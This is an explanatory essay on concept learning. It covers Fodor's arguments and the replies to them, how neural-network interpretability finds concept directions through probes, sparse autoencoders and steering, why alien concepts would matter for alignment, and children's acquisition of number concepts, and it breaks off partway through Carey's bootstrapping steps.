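# Can learners acquire genuinely new concepts, and does it matter for AI alignment?

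## What is a concept, and what would count as a new one?

A concept is a unit of thought, such as DOG, RED, SEVEN or JUSTICE. (By custom, capitals name the concept and quotation marks the word.) People use concepts to classify things, draw conclusions about them and build longer thoughts. Someone with the concept BIRD can recognise a sparrow, expect it to fly off and wonder whether birds sleep. Adults seem to have far more concepts than infants, and the obvious explanation is that they learned them. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for half a century over whether learning can produce new concepts or only rearranges what the learner had from the start. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, which start training with random parameters and finish it able to translate, write programs and prove theorems.

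### Units of thought

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out the main options: a concept may be a mental representation (roughly, a symbol in the head), an ability (such as telling cats from other things), or an abstract object (the meaning that a word expresses). Cognitive scientists mostly take concepts to be mental representations. This view is also the easiest to apply to machines, because researchers can examine a neural network's internal states. For both people and machines, a concept can be defined as a unit of thought that a learner can reuse to sort things, draw inferences and build further thoughts. In a neural network, it is an internal state that plays this role.

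Reuse is the hardest requirement to meet. English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different sounds, but Shea (2024) points out in *Concepts* that the representation that sorts the sounds need not be one that a speaker can think with. Many philosophers also require free recombination, so that anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. In an example from *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables*, an artificial agent that can use "red" only in the thought "big red car" fails this test, so it does not have the concept RED.

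A concept also differs from the information that a thinker stores with it. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles is wrong about arthritis, but he must have the concept to hold that belief. So a new belief is not automatically a new concept. But on some theories, the inferences a thinker draws with a concept partly determine which concept it is, so a large enough change of belief is also a change of concept.

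### Primitive concepts, composed concepts and expressive power

PURPLE ACCORDION is a composed concept, whose parts are PURPLE and ACCORDION. A primitive concept has none of the learner's other concepts as parts. Philosophers have long disputed whether the concepts behind ordinary single words are composed or primitive. They traditionally analysed BACHELOR as UNMARRIED plus MAN and hoped to define most words the same way, but few such definitions have survived. Philosophers defined KNOWLEDGE as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and nobody has since found a definition that the field accepts.

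A concept without conceptual parts may still have parts of some other kind. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) compares such a concept to a computer file. A text file, for example, is made of bits rather than smaller files.

The distinction matters because of expressive power, the range of things a system of representation can represent. For example, a learner might have three primitives, SMALL, RED and CIRCLE, and the connectives AND, OR and NOT. Three yes-or-no properties distinguish 2³ = 8 kinds of object, and a concept picks out some set of those kinds, so the learner can express 2⁸ = 256 different concepts. One of them is SMALL OR RED. Naming it "dax" makes it shorter to express but leaves the total at 256. Adding HEAVY as a fourth primitive doubles the kinds of object to 16 and raises the total to 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so the learner can express concepts that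 it couldn't before.

A new concept that only abbreviates a combination of existing ones can still be very useful. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot form a thought that needs six. If it first builds two chunks of three symbols and names each, it can form that thought with two symbols. The mind can now express more in practice, though its expressive power in principle hasn't changed.

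### Having a concept by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi propose measuring possession of a concept by degree, whereas people ordinarily speak of it as all or nothing. Let T(c) be the number of bits needed to specify the concept c completely, and let R(c) be the number of bits a learner must still get from outside to represent c. The degree of possession is T(c) − R(c).

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate it with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which holds about 587,000 bits. If a program has only a keyboard, the typist has to supply practically all of the book. If it has one button for the entire text, the user only has to decide to press it. With nineteen unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, the user has to supply the order, which takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. With a button for each of some 4,850 sentences, the order requires about 52,400 bits, which gives a possession of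 91 per cent. Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94 per cent because they use a natural logarithm instead of base two.

Each of these programs has a keyboard, so all have the same expressive power, but they differ enormously in how much of the book they contain. An infant and a mechanic could differ in the same way with respect to CARBURETOR. Text is only a stand-in for concepts here, and Rule and Piantadosi give no comparable figures for DOG or JUSTICE. But their measure does show that being able to represent a concept is different from having it.

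### Four grades of novelty

"New concept" can mean at least four things.

1. A new combination of concepts that the learner already holds. Fierljeppen is a Dutch sport in which contestants leap onto a pole standing in a canal and try to land as far as possible beyond the other bank. A reader who had never heard of it now has a rough concept, assembled from CANAL, POLE, JUMP and the like.

2. A new primitive, which adds expressive power. For a young schoolchild, numbers are the counting numbers, and one-half is not a number. The developmental psychologist Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, argues that the child cannot express it with the adding, subtracting and multiplying of whole numbers that she has learned so far.

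3. A concept new to humanity that people can be taught. The seventeenth-century experimenters of Florence worked with a notion of "degree of heat" that ran heat and temperature together. Later physicists separated the two, and schools now teach the difference.

4. An alien concept, one that a model uses and that nobody can effectively translate into terms humans understand. A bird supplies an analogy. The indigo bunting learns to navigate by the stars, and probably no amount of information would get its star-learning mechanism to form CARBURETOR. An alien concept would be as far out of reach for people. A concept that merely has no word yet is not alien in this sense.

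Grades 1 and 2 compare a concept with what one learner already has, and grades 3 and 4 compare it with what humans have or could have. The four grades therefore don't form a single scale, and a concept can belong to more than one. BLOCKCHAIN was new to everyone when its inventors came up with it, which puts it in grade 3, but they may well have built it entirely out of older concepts, which would also put it in grade 1.

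People often disagree about new concepts because they have different grades in mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learners can only test hypotheses they are already able to frame, and his argument is strongest against grade 2. A teacher who replies that her pupils learn new concepts every week may be thinking of grade 1. Rule and Piantadosi reject Fodor's conclusion, but they also deny that people ever gain expressive power in principle, because they think the human mind can already express any computation. They argue that a mind with limited memory and time can still do real learning. Sometimes a definition settles the matter in advance. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), a paper on language models, defines a concept as a hidden variable whose values are human-interpretable attributes, such as tense or sentiment. Under that definition, nothing can belong to grade 4, whatever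 happens inside the network.

### How a neural network represents things

A neural network converts an input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers and runs them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors. A language model is first trained to predict the next word or piece of a word. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Activations are the lists of numbers that an input produces as it passes through the layers, so they change with every input. Researchers look in the activations for anything that resembles a concept.

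Researchers rarely find one number in a network's activations for DOG and another for BRIDGE. A common working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) gives its usual form as x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where x is the activation and b is a fixed offset. Each d is the direction of one feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, and each f is the strength of that feature. For any one input, most of the strengths are zero.

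As a toy example, suppose that an activation has three numbers (a large model's has thousands) and that the direction for BRIDGE is (0.6, 0, 0.8). An activation's score is its dot product with this direction, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A sentence about a viaduct produces the activation (3, 1, 2) and scores 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. A sentence about soup produces (1, 4, −0.5) and scores 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2. Any cut-off between the two scores separates the sentences. Researchers can also change the activation while the model runs, which they call steering. Adding two units of the BRIDGE direction to the soup activation gives (2.2, 4, 1.1), which scores 2.2, and the model may then mention bridges in its answer.

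An activation of three numbers, however, has room for only three directions at right angles to one another, and researchers assume that models represent far more features than an activation has numbers. If they are right, some of the directions must overlap. If RIVER lay along (0, 0.6, 0.8), each unit of RIVER would add 0.64 to the BRIDGE score even without a bridge in the input.

One way to find a direction is to train a probe. A researcher collects sentences that mention bridges and sentences that don't, records the activations for each, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights form a direction. The researcher has to choose the concept beforehand, so a probe cannot find a concept that nobody has thought of.

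A sparse autoencoder does not need such a choice. It is a second network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of them above zero, and then rebuilds the original activation from that list. Each entry in the list has its own direction. Researchers read through the inputs that make an entry large and work out what it might stand for. The method's main assumptions are that features are sparse and linear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, training to rebuild activations cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

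Finding a direction in a model's activations that correlates with bridges isn't enough to show that the model represents bridges. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three criteria for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model perform worse. Third, misrepresentation must be possible, meaning that a researcher can alter the activations to make the model mistake an input for one that has the property.

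The best-known example meets these criteria fairly well. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found with a sparse autoencoder in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature can affect what the model writes, but it is harder to infer from such an extreme intervention how much the model relies on the feature at ordinary strength.

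Autoencoder features capture recombination less well. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active for "yellow shovel" should include those active for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues tested this on 200 series of phrases, adding up to five adjectives to each noun, mostly in a small model, Gemma 3 270M. As they added adjectives, some of the noun's features stopped being active. In an artificial test with known directions, a wide enough autoencoder kept nearly all of the features, so the method can succeed under ideal conditions. The fault may lie in how the autoencoder divides up real activations, or the network itself may not combine YELLOW and SHOVEL as simply as a person seems to.

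### Why alignment researchers ask

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and people state their intentions in human concepts. An instruction never to deceive a customer depends on DECEIVE, and so does a probe for deception, because someone has to label its training examples. Both work only if the system has a concept close enough to the human one. If the system uses a grade 3 concept, people can perhaps learn it and use it to supervise the system. If the concept is grade 4, people could not mention it in an instruction or recognise it in an activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat the scarcity of alien concepts as a precondition for interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, which might be unworkable if such concepts were common and important to a model's computation. They don't argue that alien concepts are scarce, but leave it as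 a conjecture.

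## Why did Jerry Fodor argue that concepts cannot be learned, and how have critics answered?

From 1975 onwards, Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a new primitive concept, meaning one that isn't made up of other concepts. In 1981 he added that nearly every concept expressed by a single word, including CARBURETOR, is primitive and therefore innate. Philosophers call this thesis radical concept nativism. Few of them believe it, but they disagree about where the argument fails, and some researchers who reject the thesis accept most of the reasoning. The linguist Ray Jackendoff, for example, endorsed Fodor's logic and objected only to his claim that the concepts expressed by single words are primitive.

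Fodor began by separating learning from other ways of acquiring a concept. If a blow to the head leaves someone with the concept SATURN, she has acquired it without learning it, because the blow gave her no evidence about Saturn. Fodor held that to learn a concept, someone must have experiences that provide evidence about what it applies to. The only such process he could think of was forming and testing hypotheses. His model was a standard laboratory task, which Laurence and Margolis (2002) illustrate in *Radical Concept Nativism* with the made-up word "flurg". A participant looks at cards, says which are flurg, and hears each time whether she was right. She may start with the hypothesis that flurg things are circles and end with the hypothesis that they are green.

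### 1975: learning cannot add expressive power

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor's conclusion was about expressive power. His argument has four premises:

1. To learn a concept is to frame hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against evidence.
2. A learner can frame hypotheses only with concepts she already has.
3. If she can compose the target concept from those concepts, she could express it all along, so learning it adds nothing to her expressive power.
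4. If she cannot compose it from them, she cannot frame the correct hypothesis, so she cannot learn it.

Therefore, learning never increases a mind's expressive power.

Rule and Piantadosi compare such a mind to a programming language. Writing more programs in Python doesn't let the language express anything it couldn't express before. Fodor accepted that a person whose memory improves may be able to think thoughts that were once too long for her. But he set memory limits aside as theoretically uninteresting and discussed minds with unlimited resources.

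### A worked example: learning what a "dax" is

Suppose an experimenter uses "dax" for any card that is small or red. A learner has the concepts SMALL and RED, and the connectives AND and OR. To keep the example short, suppose she considers only four hypotheses. At first she thinks the two simpler ones are more likely, and she assumes the experimenter mislabels one card in ten.

The first card shows a large red triangle, and the experimenter calls it a dax. For each hypothesis, the learner multiplies her initial belief (the prior) by the probability of that label if the hypothesis is true. RED gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, SMALL gets 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, SMALL AND RED gets 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and SMALL OR RED gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The four products add up to 0.5, so she divides each by 0.5 to make the total 1 again. The second card shows a small blue triangle, which is also a dax, and she repeats the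 calculation.

| Hypothesis: a dax is anything that is… | Before any card | After the large red triangle | After the small blue triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 30% | 54% | 12.4% |
| SMALL | 30% | 6% | 12.4% |
| SMALL AND RED | 20% | 4% | 0.9% |
| SMALL OR RED | 20% | 36% | 74.3% |

The learner now mostly believes the correct hypothesis, SMALL OR RED. But that hypothesis was in the table before she saw a card, and the cards only made her more confident in it. If the experimenter had used "dax" for heavy things and the learner had no concept HEAVY, the hypothesis that "dax" means HEAVY would have had a prior of zero. Zero multiplied by anything is zero, so no number of cards would have raised its probability. Fodor concluded that psychologists who say they study concept learning are really studying how people come to believe things, which he called belief fixation.

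*Fodor on Concepts* (2013), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, defends this part of the argument as beyond dispute, since no inductive method can begin without a set of hypotheses to choose from. Some Bayesian models learn their own priors, but Fodor could reply that they must still start with a larger space of hypotheses in which to learn them.

### 1981: most single-word concepts are primitive

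The 1975 argument would be harmless if a small stock of innate concepts were enough to build all the others. David Hume thought that sensory concepts were such a stock. In a short abstract for a 2005 workshop, printed in Niyogi, Snedeker and colleagues' *Solutions to Fodor’s Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), Fodor wrote that Hume was right about the logic and wrong about the building. He had made the case at length in a 1981 essay:

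1. Nobody can learn a primitive concept.
2. Most concepts behind single words are primitive, because attempts to define them in terms of other concepts have failed.
3. A concept that people have without learning it is innate.

Therefore, most concepts behind single words are innate.

The second premise is an empirical claim, and Fodor's best-known example for it is the verb "paint". One might define painting something as covering it with paint, but when a paint factory explodes and covers the bystanders, it doesn't paint them. Requiring a person to do the covering isn't enough, because someone who kicks over a bucket and covers her shoes hasn't painted them. Requiring her to do it on purpose isn't enough either, because Michelangelo covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel on purpose, yet he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. The definition could also require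 that covering the surface be the person's main aim, but that is Michelangelo's main aim when he dips his brush, and he isn't painting the brush. Laurence and Margolis point out that some of these descriptions may be odd to say rather than false, in which case a definition might survive them.

Many psychologists had replaced definitions with prototypes, which list the features that members of a category tend to have. Fodor replied that prototypes don't combine as concepts do. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish is something like a trout. But a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which nobody could work out from the prototypes for "pet" and "fish".

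People usually acquire the concept DOORKNOB after encountering doorknobs, so if they don't learn primitive concepts, experience must play some other role. In 1981, Fodor proposed that this role is triggering, in which some experience activates a dormant innate concept. The experience causes the activation but doesn't serve as evidence. In principle, the trigger could be unrelated to the concept. For example, a mind could be built so that seeing a swan for the first time activated SATURN.

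Adults know at least 60,000 words, so on this view they have at least 60,000 innate concepts, along with dormant ones for devices nobody has invented yet. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have foreseen carburettors. Laurence and Margolis find the objection unhelpful because it gives a reason to doubt the conclusion without identifying a false premise. Fodor ended his essay by writing, "I am not convinced myself."

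The 1981 version left room for learning composed concepts. Fodor suggested that a mind might keep untested hypotheses separate from the rest of its thinking. A concept such as BIG RED BARN would then become available for reasoning and memory only once evidence had confirmed it. Jackendoff and the psychologist Steven Pinker accept this picture of learning and argue that many more single-word concepts are composed than Fodor allowed. If they are right, people learn many concepts, but each is a new combination of old ones (grade 1).

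### 2008: nobody can learn any concept

In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor withdrew the exception for composed concepts. He no longer needed the claim that most concepts are primitive, and wrote that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused". His example was GREEN OR TRIANGULAR:

1. The only way to learn a concept is to frame and test hypotheses about what it applies to.
2. To learn GREEN OR TRIANGULAR in this way, a learner must consider the hypothesis that the things in question are the green or triangular ones.
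3. Anyone who considers that hypothesis is able to think of things as green or triangular.
4. Anyone able to think of things as green or triangular already has the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR.
5. Nobody can learn a concept that she already has.

Therefore, nobody can learn GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, and the same reasoning applies to every other concept.

By this time Fodor also doubted that unlearned concepts had to be innate, and proposed that people acquire them in two stages. To acquire the concept DOORKNOB, a learner first forms a stereotype, a statistical summary of the doorknobs she has come across. Fodor accepted that she learns the stereotype but denied that it is the concept. A brain process then takes her from the stereotype to DOORKNOB. This process involves no reasoning, and psychology cannot explain it. Fodor compared it loosely to a landscape of attractors, where a stereotype rolls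 into a low point if it comes close enough. He gave little further detail.

In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) argue that the proposal is inconsistent with the argument that led to it. If all learning is hypothesis testing, a learner must already have a stereotype to test whether it is the right one, so she cannot learn stereotypes either. If she can learn stereotypes in some other way, perhaps she can learn concepts that way too.

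They also argue that culture affects concepts in ways that a purely biological process could not explain. People across cultures largely agree on the best examples of the basic colours but draw the boundaries between them differently, and children pick up the local boundaries as they learn their language. Similar stereotypes therefore lead to different concepts. People also watched rocks fall for thousands of years before anyone had Newton's concept of GRAVITY. Fodor could say that physics students form a new stereotype, but this reply doesn't work for colours.

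### Learning a dance

Margolis and Laurence answer the 2008 argument with the example of a student of Scottish country dancing who missed the class on a dance called Maxwell's Rant. She watches from the side while the others practise and builds up a description of the sequence, correcting it as she goes, until she notices the one step she had left out. She is now sure what the whole sequence is, though she has yet to put the full description together. When she does, she forms a new composed concept, but she already had all the evidence for it, so she didn't need the concept in order to test it.

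A less confident student might put the full description together and then watch once more to check it. She has the concept before she finishes testing it, so Fodor would say that she cannot be learning it. Margolis and Laurence reply that learning takes time and that acquiring the concept can be part of it. Nobody can learn a concept that she already has, but this can reasonably require only that she lack the concept when she begins to learn, as the student did.

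They also deny that learning always involves hypotheses. Someone who knows BLACK and SWAN and sees a black swan for the first time will form BLACK SWAN without any hypothesis. Fodor could refuse to call this learning, but it has little in common with acquiring a concept from a blow to the head. Her visual system reliably picks up information about what is in front of her, and the concept she forms matches what she saw.

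These replies defeat the 2008 argument, because Fodor presented it as showing that concept learning is impossible in principle, and a single possible case refutes that. But they don't affect his 1975 conclusion about expressive power, because the dancer and the birdwatcher have only combined concepts they already had.

### Learning a new primitive

Laurence and Margolis try to show that people can learn new primitives as well. For the sake of argument, they use Fodor's own account of what it takes to have a primitive concept. On his theory, a symbol in someone's head means ZEBRA if zebras reliably cause it to become active. A horse seen in bad light may activate it too, but only because zebras do, whereas zebras would activate it even if horses didn't. The person doesn't need any particular belief about zebras.

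Something has to maintain this link between the symbol and zebras, and Laurence and Margolis call it a sustaining mechanism. A child can build one when she meets an unfamiliar animal. She creates a new mental symbol for it, which at first means nothing, and records how the animal looks, moves and sounds. Things with a similar appearance then begin to activate the symbol. She also assumes that animals of one kind share some hidden nature that causes their appearance, so she will stop applying the symbol to a painted horse once she discovers the paint. Zebras now activate the symbol reliably and other things do so only by mistake, so by Fodor's own standard she has acquired the concept ZEBRA, without ever testing a hypothesis about what ZEBRA means.

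Experiments suggest that children have the dispositions this account requires. Barbara Landau and her colleagues showed three-year-olds an unfamiliar object, called it a "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. The children accepted 95 per cent of the objects with the same shape and 60 per cent of those with a different shape. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds whether a dog would still be a dog without its insides, or without its fur. The children said more often that removing the insides would change what it was than that removing the fur would. They didn't treat the insides of containers such as jars as important. Neither study followed a child as she acquired a concept, so the results support the claim that children have these dispositions, but not the account as a whole.

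Fodor objected that even if a child acquires the concept ZEBRA by learning facts about zebras, it doesn't follow that she learns the concept. The beliefs that link a symbol to its object may be false or even irrational. The ancient Greeks, for example, could think about stars even though they took them for holes in the sky. Margolis and Laurence answer that Fodor has to show that nobody ever learns a concept in this way, and a few unusual cases don't show that. Ordinarily, the child's information about zebras comes from zebras and links her symbol to them.

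Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, accepts that someone could learn a primitive concept like this but doubts that children do. He objects that believing in some hidden nature doesn't settle which kind of thing the child has in mind. A glass of milk is a liquid with a certain chemistry, but also something an animal produced to feed its young. If intelligent reptiles on another planet made a chemically identical liquid in a laboratory, Cain argues, it wouldn't be milk. A child who thinks "that kind of stuff" therefore needs some idea of which kind of nature matters, and Cain doubts that she has the evidence to choose.

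Cain's objection makes it harder to say how many of their concepts children learn in this way, but it doesn't restore Fodor's claim that learning a primitive concept is impossible. If the causal theory of meaning is right, Laurence and Margolis have described a new primitive (grade 2). They argue that the premise that a learner can frame hypotheses only about concepts she already has is irrelevant here, because the child doesn't need a hypothesis about ZEBRA. But they concede that every existing theory of meaning, including the one they borrow, faces serious difficulties.

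Ned Block offers another route to new primitives. When he took his first physics course, he met "energy", "momentum", "mass" and "acceleration" all at once, and nobody defined them in words he already knew. He learned how they relate to one another and how to use them to solve problems. If a concept's place in such a network gives it its meaning, a learner can acquire several new concepts together without composing any of them from old ones. Laurence and Margolis agree that Fodor overlooked this possibility. They worry that if every connection in the network contributes to a concept's meaning, two people with different beliefs can never share a concept, and that if only some connections do, nobody has found a way to say which.

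### Thinking something by luck

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, grants Fodor that all concept learning is hypothesis testing, but rejects the premise that anyone who considers a hypothesis was already able to think it. Suppose Cindy shakes a bag of 10,000 numbered balls and draws number 58. She had no ability to draw that ball, even though she did, and she would almost certainly fail if she tried again. Similarly, a learner might hit on a thought by chance without having been able to think it beforehand.

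This would be a mere curiosity if people went through their hypotheses in order. But many cognitive scientists think that people approximate Bayesian reasoning by random sampling, because they could never go through an enormous space of hypotheses one by one. Deigan's main example is a model of how children learn about magnets, by Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum. The model represents a theory as a set of laws about which objects interact. It works as follows:

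1. It generates a theory at random from a grammar, a set of rules for writing theories. Some of the rules introduce new properties.
2. It replaces a randomly chosen part of the theory with new random material.
3. If the new version explains the observations better, the model keeps it. If not, it usually goes back to the old version, though it sometimes keeps the worse one so as not to get stuck.
4. It repeats this many times and becomes less and less willing to accept a worse theory.

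Suppose a child divides objects into magnets, which attract one another, and everything else. Then she sees a paper clip stick to a magnet but not to another paper clip. A random change to her theory introduces a third group, of things that magnets attract but that don't attract each other. The new theory fits what she has seen, so she keeps using it. Now she can think about magnetic things whenever she likes, so she has the concept MAGNETIC. She couldn't do this before the change, so on Deigan's account she has learned the concept by testing a hypothesis.

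Deigan argues that the grammar builds theories as it goes, so the theory need not already have been in the child's mind the way ball 58 was in the bag. Someone who knows the rules of chess can likewise produce a legal sequence of moves without storing every legal sequence in her head.

A harder objection is that testing a theory is systematic, not a matter of luck, so the child must be able to think the theory by the time she tests it. Deigan replies by comparing her to a terrible golfer whose ball bounces off a tree and stops a foot from the hole. The golfer can make the last putt, but that doesn't mean he can play the whole hole that well. Deigan admits that some learners might be able to repeat a thought as soon as they have had it. Such a learner would have the concept before testing the theory, and whether people are like this is an empirical question.

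Rule and Piantadosi note that Deigan's reply doesn't apply to learners that choose hypotheses without randomness. The reply also doesn't refute Fodor's 1975 conclusion. MAGNETIC isn't a combination of concepts that the child was using before, so it looks like a new primitive, but the grammar could produce theories containing it from the start. Ullman and his co-authors acknowledge that in one sense their learner begins with every concept it can ever reach. Deigan thinks they concede too much. He is right that being able to generate a theory by luck is different from having its concepts, but the learner can still consider only theories that its grammar can generate.

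### No power left to gain

Rule and Piantadosi go further than Fodor on expressive power, since they hold that people have none left to gain in principle. They base this on an idea from the theory of computation, the Turing-universal system, which can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Very simple systems can be Turing-universal. For example, Rule 110 is a row of black and white squares with eight rules that set each square's next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

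Alan Turing based his original machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and people can learn to use and reason about universal systems. Rule and Piantadosi infer that human minds are universal too. If concepts are computations, a mind with unlimited resources can already express all of them, so it makes no sense to define acquiring a concept as gaining the power to express it. But real minds have limited memory and time, so they can still gain expressive power in practice by naming useful combinations, which psychologists call chunking.

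Rule and Piantadosi answer the 1981 argument by saying that a concept without conceptual parts may have parts of another kind. A mind must be able to tell DOG from CAT, so the two must differ in some way, and if concepts are computations, they consist of simpler computations. A learner could then build hypotheses from these simpler parts without already having the concept. This would also explain why nobody can define "paint", since the concept may have an exact definition in terms of computations for which people have no words. Fodor could reply that the simpler computations must then be innate, but a few simple operations are far easier to accept as innate than 60,000 concepts.

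Rule and Piantadosi concede that structure alone doesn't answer Fodor's 2008 argument, in which composed concepts are no easier to learn than primitive ones. Their response is to measure possession by degree, so that a learner has more of a concept the less outside information she still needs. In a Bayesian model, picking out a hypothesis with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. In the dax example, SMALL OR RED began at 20 per cent, so the learner needed 2.3 bits. Two cards raised the probability to 74.3 per cent, leaving 0.4 bits. Fodor called this process belief fixation, but Rule and Piantadosi count the reduction of almost two bits as partly acquiring the concept.

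Their measure also allows for concepts that are harder to learn than their content alone would suggest. People are used to thinking of space and time as Newton did, so a student may need more information to grasp RELATIVITY than it takes to write the concept down. Rule and Piantadosi call such a concept mildly "anti-possessed", because the student's existing habits of thought make it harder for her to learn.

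A defender of Fodor could say that all this fails to address his argument, because the learner could express SMALL OR RED before she saw any cards. Rule and Piantadosi answer with an analogy about gathering avocados. If someone gathers four and now has ten, she started with six, and nobody would say that she had ten all along because she could have gathered more. The analogy works well against the claim that people possess every concept they could ever form.

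Their argument about universality is weaker because it assumes that a concept is only a computation. Under the causal theory that Laurence and Margolis borrowed from Fodor, a symbol means ZEBRA partly because of its link to real zebras. On that theory, a mind could run every possible computation and still lack the concept.

### Two kinds of expressive power

The philosopher Georges Rey replied in 2014 to Carey's claim that children build number concepts that they could not express before. As Rule and Piantadosi report, he distinguished semantic expressive power, which is everything a mind's system of representation could express, from functioning psychological expressive power, which is what a person can actually use in her thinking. Rey accepts that learning increases functioning power, perhaps greatly, but holds that it does not change semantic power. He therefore rejects none of the 1975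 premises, and only limits what follows from them. On his view, people can start using concepts they never used before, but they cannot gain a primitive that their system could not already express.

Carey answered that Rey's way of speaking makes the possession of concepts "unproblematic, but empty". Everyone agrees that a newborn who will one day think about carburettors has the potential to do so. If that potential counts as having the concept, even the strongest opponent of innate ideas has to agree that CARBURETOR is innate. A commenter on the Faculty of Language post similarly argued that if "innate" only means that a brain can represent something, calling CARBURETOR innate means that human brains can represent it and cat brains cannot.

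At the 2005 workshop, Sourabh Niyogi suggested that the two sides are counting different things. A child's theory of the world at any given time makes certain concepts available to her. If we count only those concepts, she gains new ones whenever her theory changes, but if we count all the concepts from all the theories she could ever reach, the total never changes. Niyogi concluded that the choice between the two counts is arbitrary.

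The question being asked determines which count to use. A teacher needs the first count to find out whether a child will understand a sentence today. She would need the second to find out whether there is anything the child could never come to understand, but nobody knows how to make that count for a human being.

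## Do children build number concepts that they did not start with?

Psychologists have a fairly detailed list of what infants start with for number, so they can ask whether it includes a given concept that older children use. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), Carey argues that it does not include SEVEN, and that children build SEVEN as a new primitive (grade 2) when they learn to count.

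### What infants start with

Infants have two systems that carry information about number. The first tracks individual objects. An infant who sees three crackers holds three symbols in working memory, one for each cracker. She can match them one to one with another set, and she can add or drop a symbol when a cracker is added or taken away. But none of the symbols means "three". Infants can hold only three symbols at once, and most adults can hold no more than four.

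The second is the approximate number system, which estimates how many things there are. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, describes an experiment in which newborns heard sequences of 4 or 12 syllables and saw pictures of 4 or 12 objects. They looked longer at the picture with as many objects as there were syllables. In further experiments, newborns could distinguish numbers in a ratio of three to one (6 and 18) but not two to one (4 and 8). Precision improves with age, but the errors still grow in proportion to the number. If the typical error were 15 per cent, estimates of 7 would miss by about one and estimates of 70 by about ten.

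Neither system can represent exactly seven. Seven objects are too many for the first system to hold, and the second, approximate system can't reliably tell seven from eight. Carey puts the limit for young preschoolers at a ratio of three to four or four to five, and seven to eight is a finer difference. The approximate system also can't represent exactly one, so it can't represent adding exactly one. Carey counts grammar as a third source of number, since "a dog" differs from "dogs" and some languages have special forms for two or three things, but grammar makes these distinctions only up to about three.

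### From "one" to counting

Soon after their second birthday, middle-class American children learn to recite the number words while pointing at one object per word. To find out whether they also know what the words mean, psychologists use the Give-N task. The experimenter first asks the child to count some objects and notes which number words the child uses, typically the first ten. The experimenter then shows her a pile of toy fish and asks her to put, say, two of them in a pond.

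Many two-year-olds can give one fish when asked for one, but treat every other number word as meaning something like "some". Psychologists call them one-knowers. Seven to nine months later, a one-knower becomes a two-knower, who can give one or two fish but not three. She then becomes a three-knower and sometimes a four-knower. At about three and a half, she can suddenly give any number she can count to, usually without first learning "five" by itself. She now knows the cardinal principle, that the last word of a count is the number of things counted.

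Carey reports that a child who is a two-knower in Give-N is also a two-knower in other tasks, where she has to estimate the size of a set or say what number results from adding one object to it.

Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel, who began the modern study of counting in 1978, believe that children have the natural numbers from birth. They found that young children will start a count from a different object but reject a count that skips an object or changes the order of the words. On this view, a two-year-old already has the concept SEVEN and is slow only to learn which word expresses it. Spelke accepts that Give-N cannot rule this out, because it tests concepts and words together. However, Gelman and Gallistel traced the innate numbers to the approximate system. Carey points out in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011) that Gelman has since acknowledged that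 this system has no exact representation of the number one. Gelman, Gallistel and Alan Leslie have therefore added an innate concept ONE to the theory. Carey knows of no evidence for it in infants, and says that such evidence would refute her own account.

### Quinian bootstrapping, step by step

Carey calls her alternative Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. It works as follows:

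1. The child memorises the count list and learns to say one word per object. The words are placeholders. She knows their order, but otherwise "one, two, three, four" means no more to her than "a, b, c, d".
2. Separately, she gives meanings to the first few words. She stores a mental model of a set with one member, and applies "one" to any set that she can match with it. She does the same for "two", "three" and sometimes "four".
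3. She notices a coincidence. When she counts three objects she ends on "three", which is also what she would have called them without counting.
4. She lines up two orders. "Two" comes after "one" in the list, and a set of two is a set of one with another object added. "Three" comes after "two", and a set of three is a set of two with another object added.
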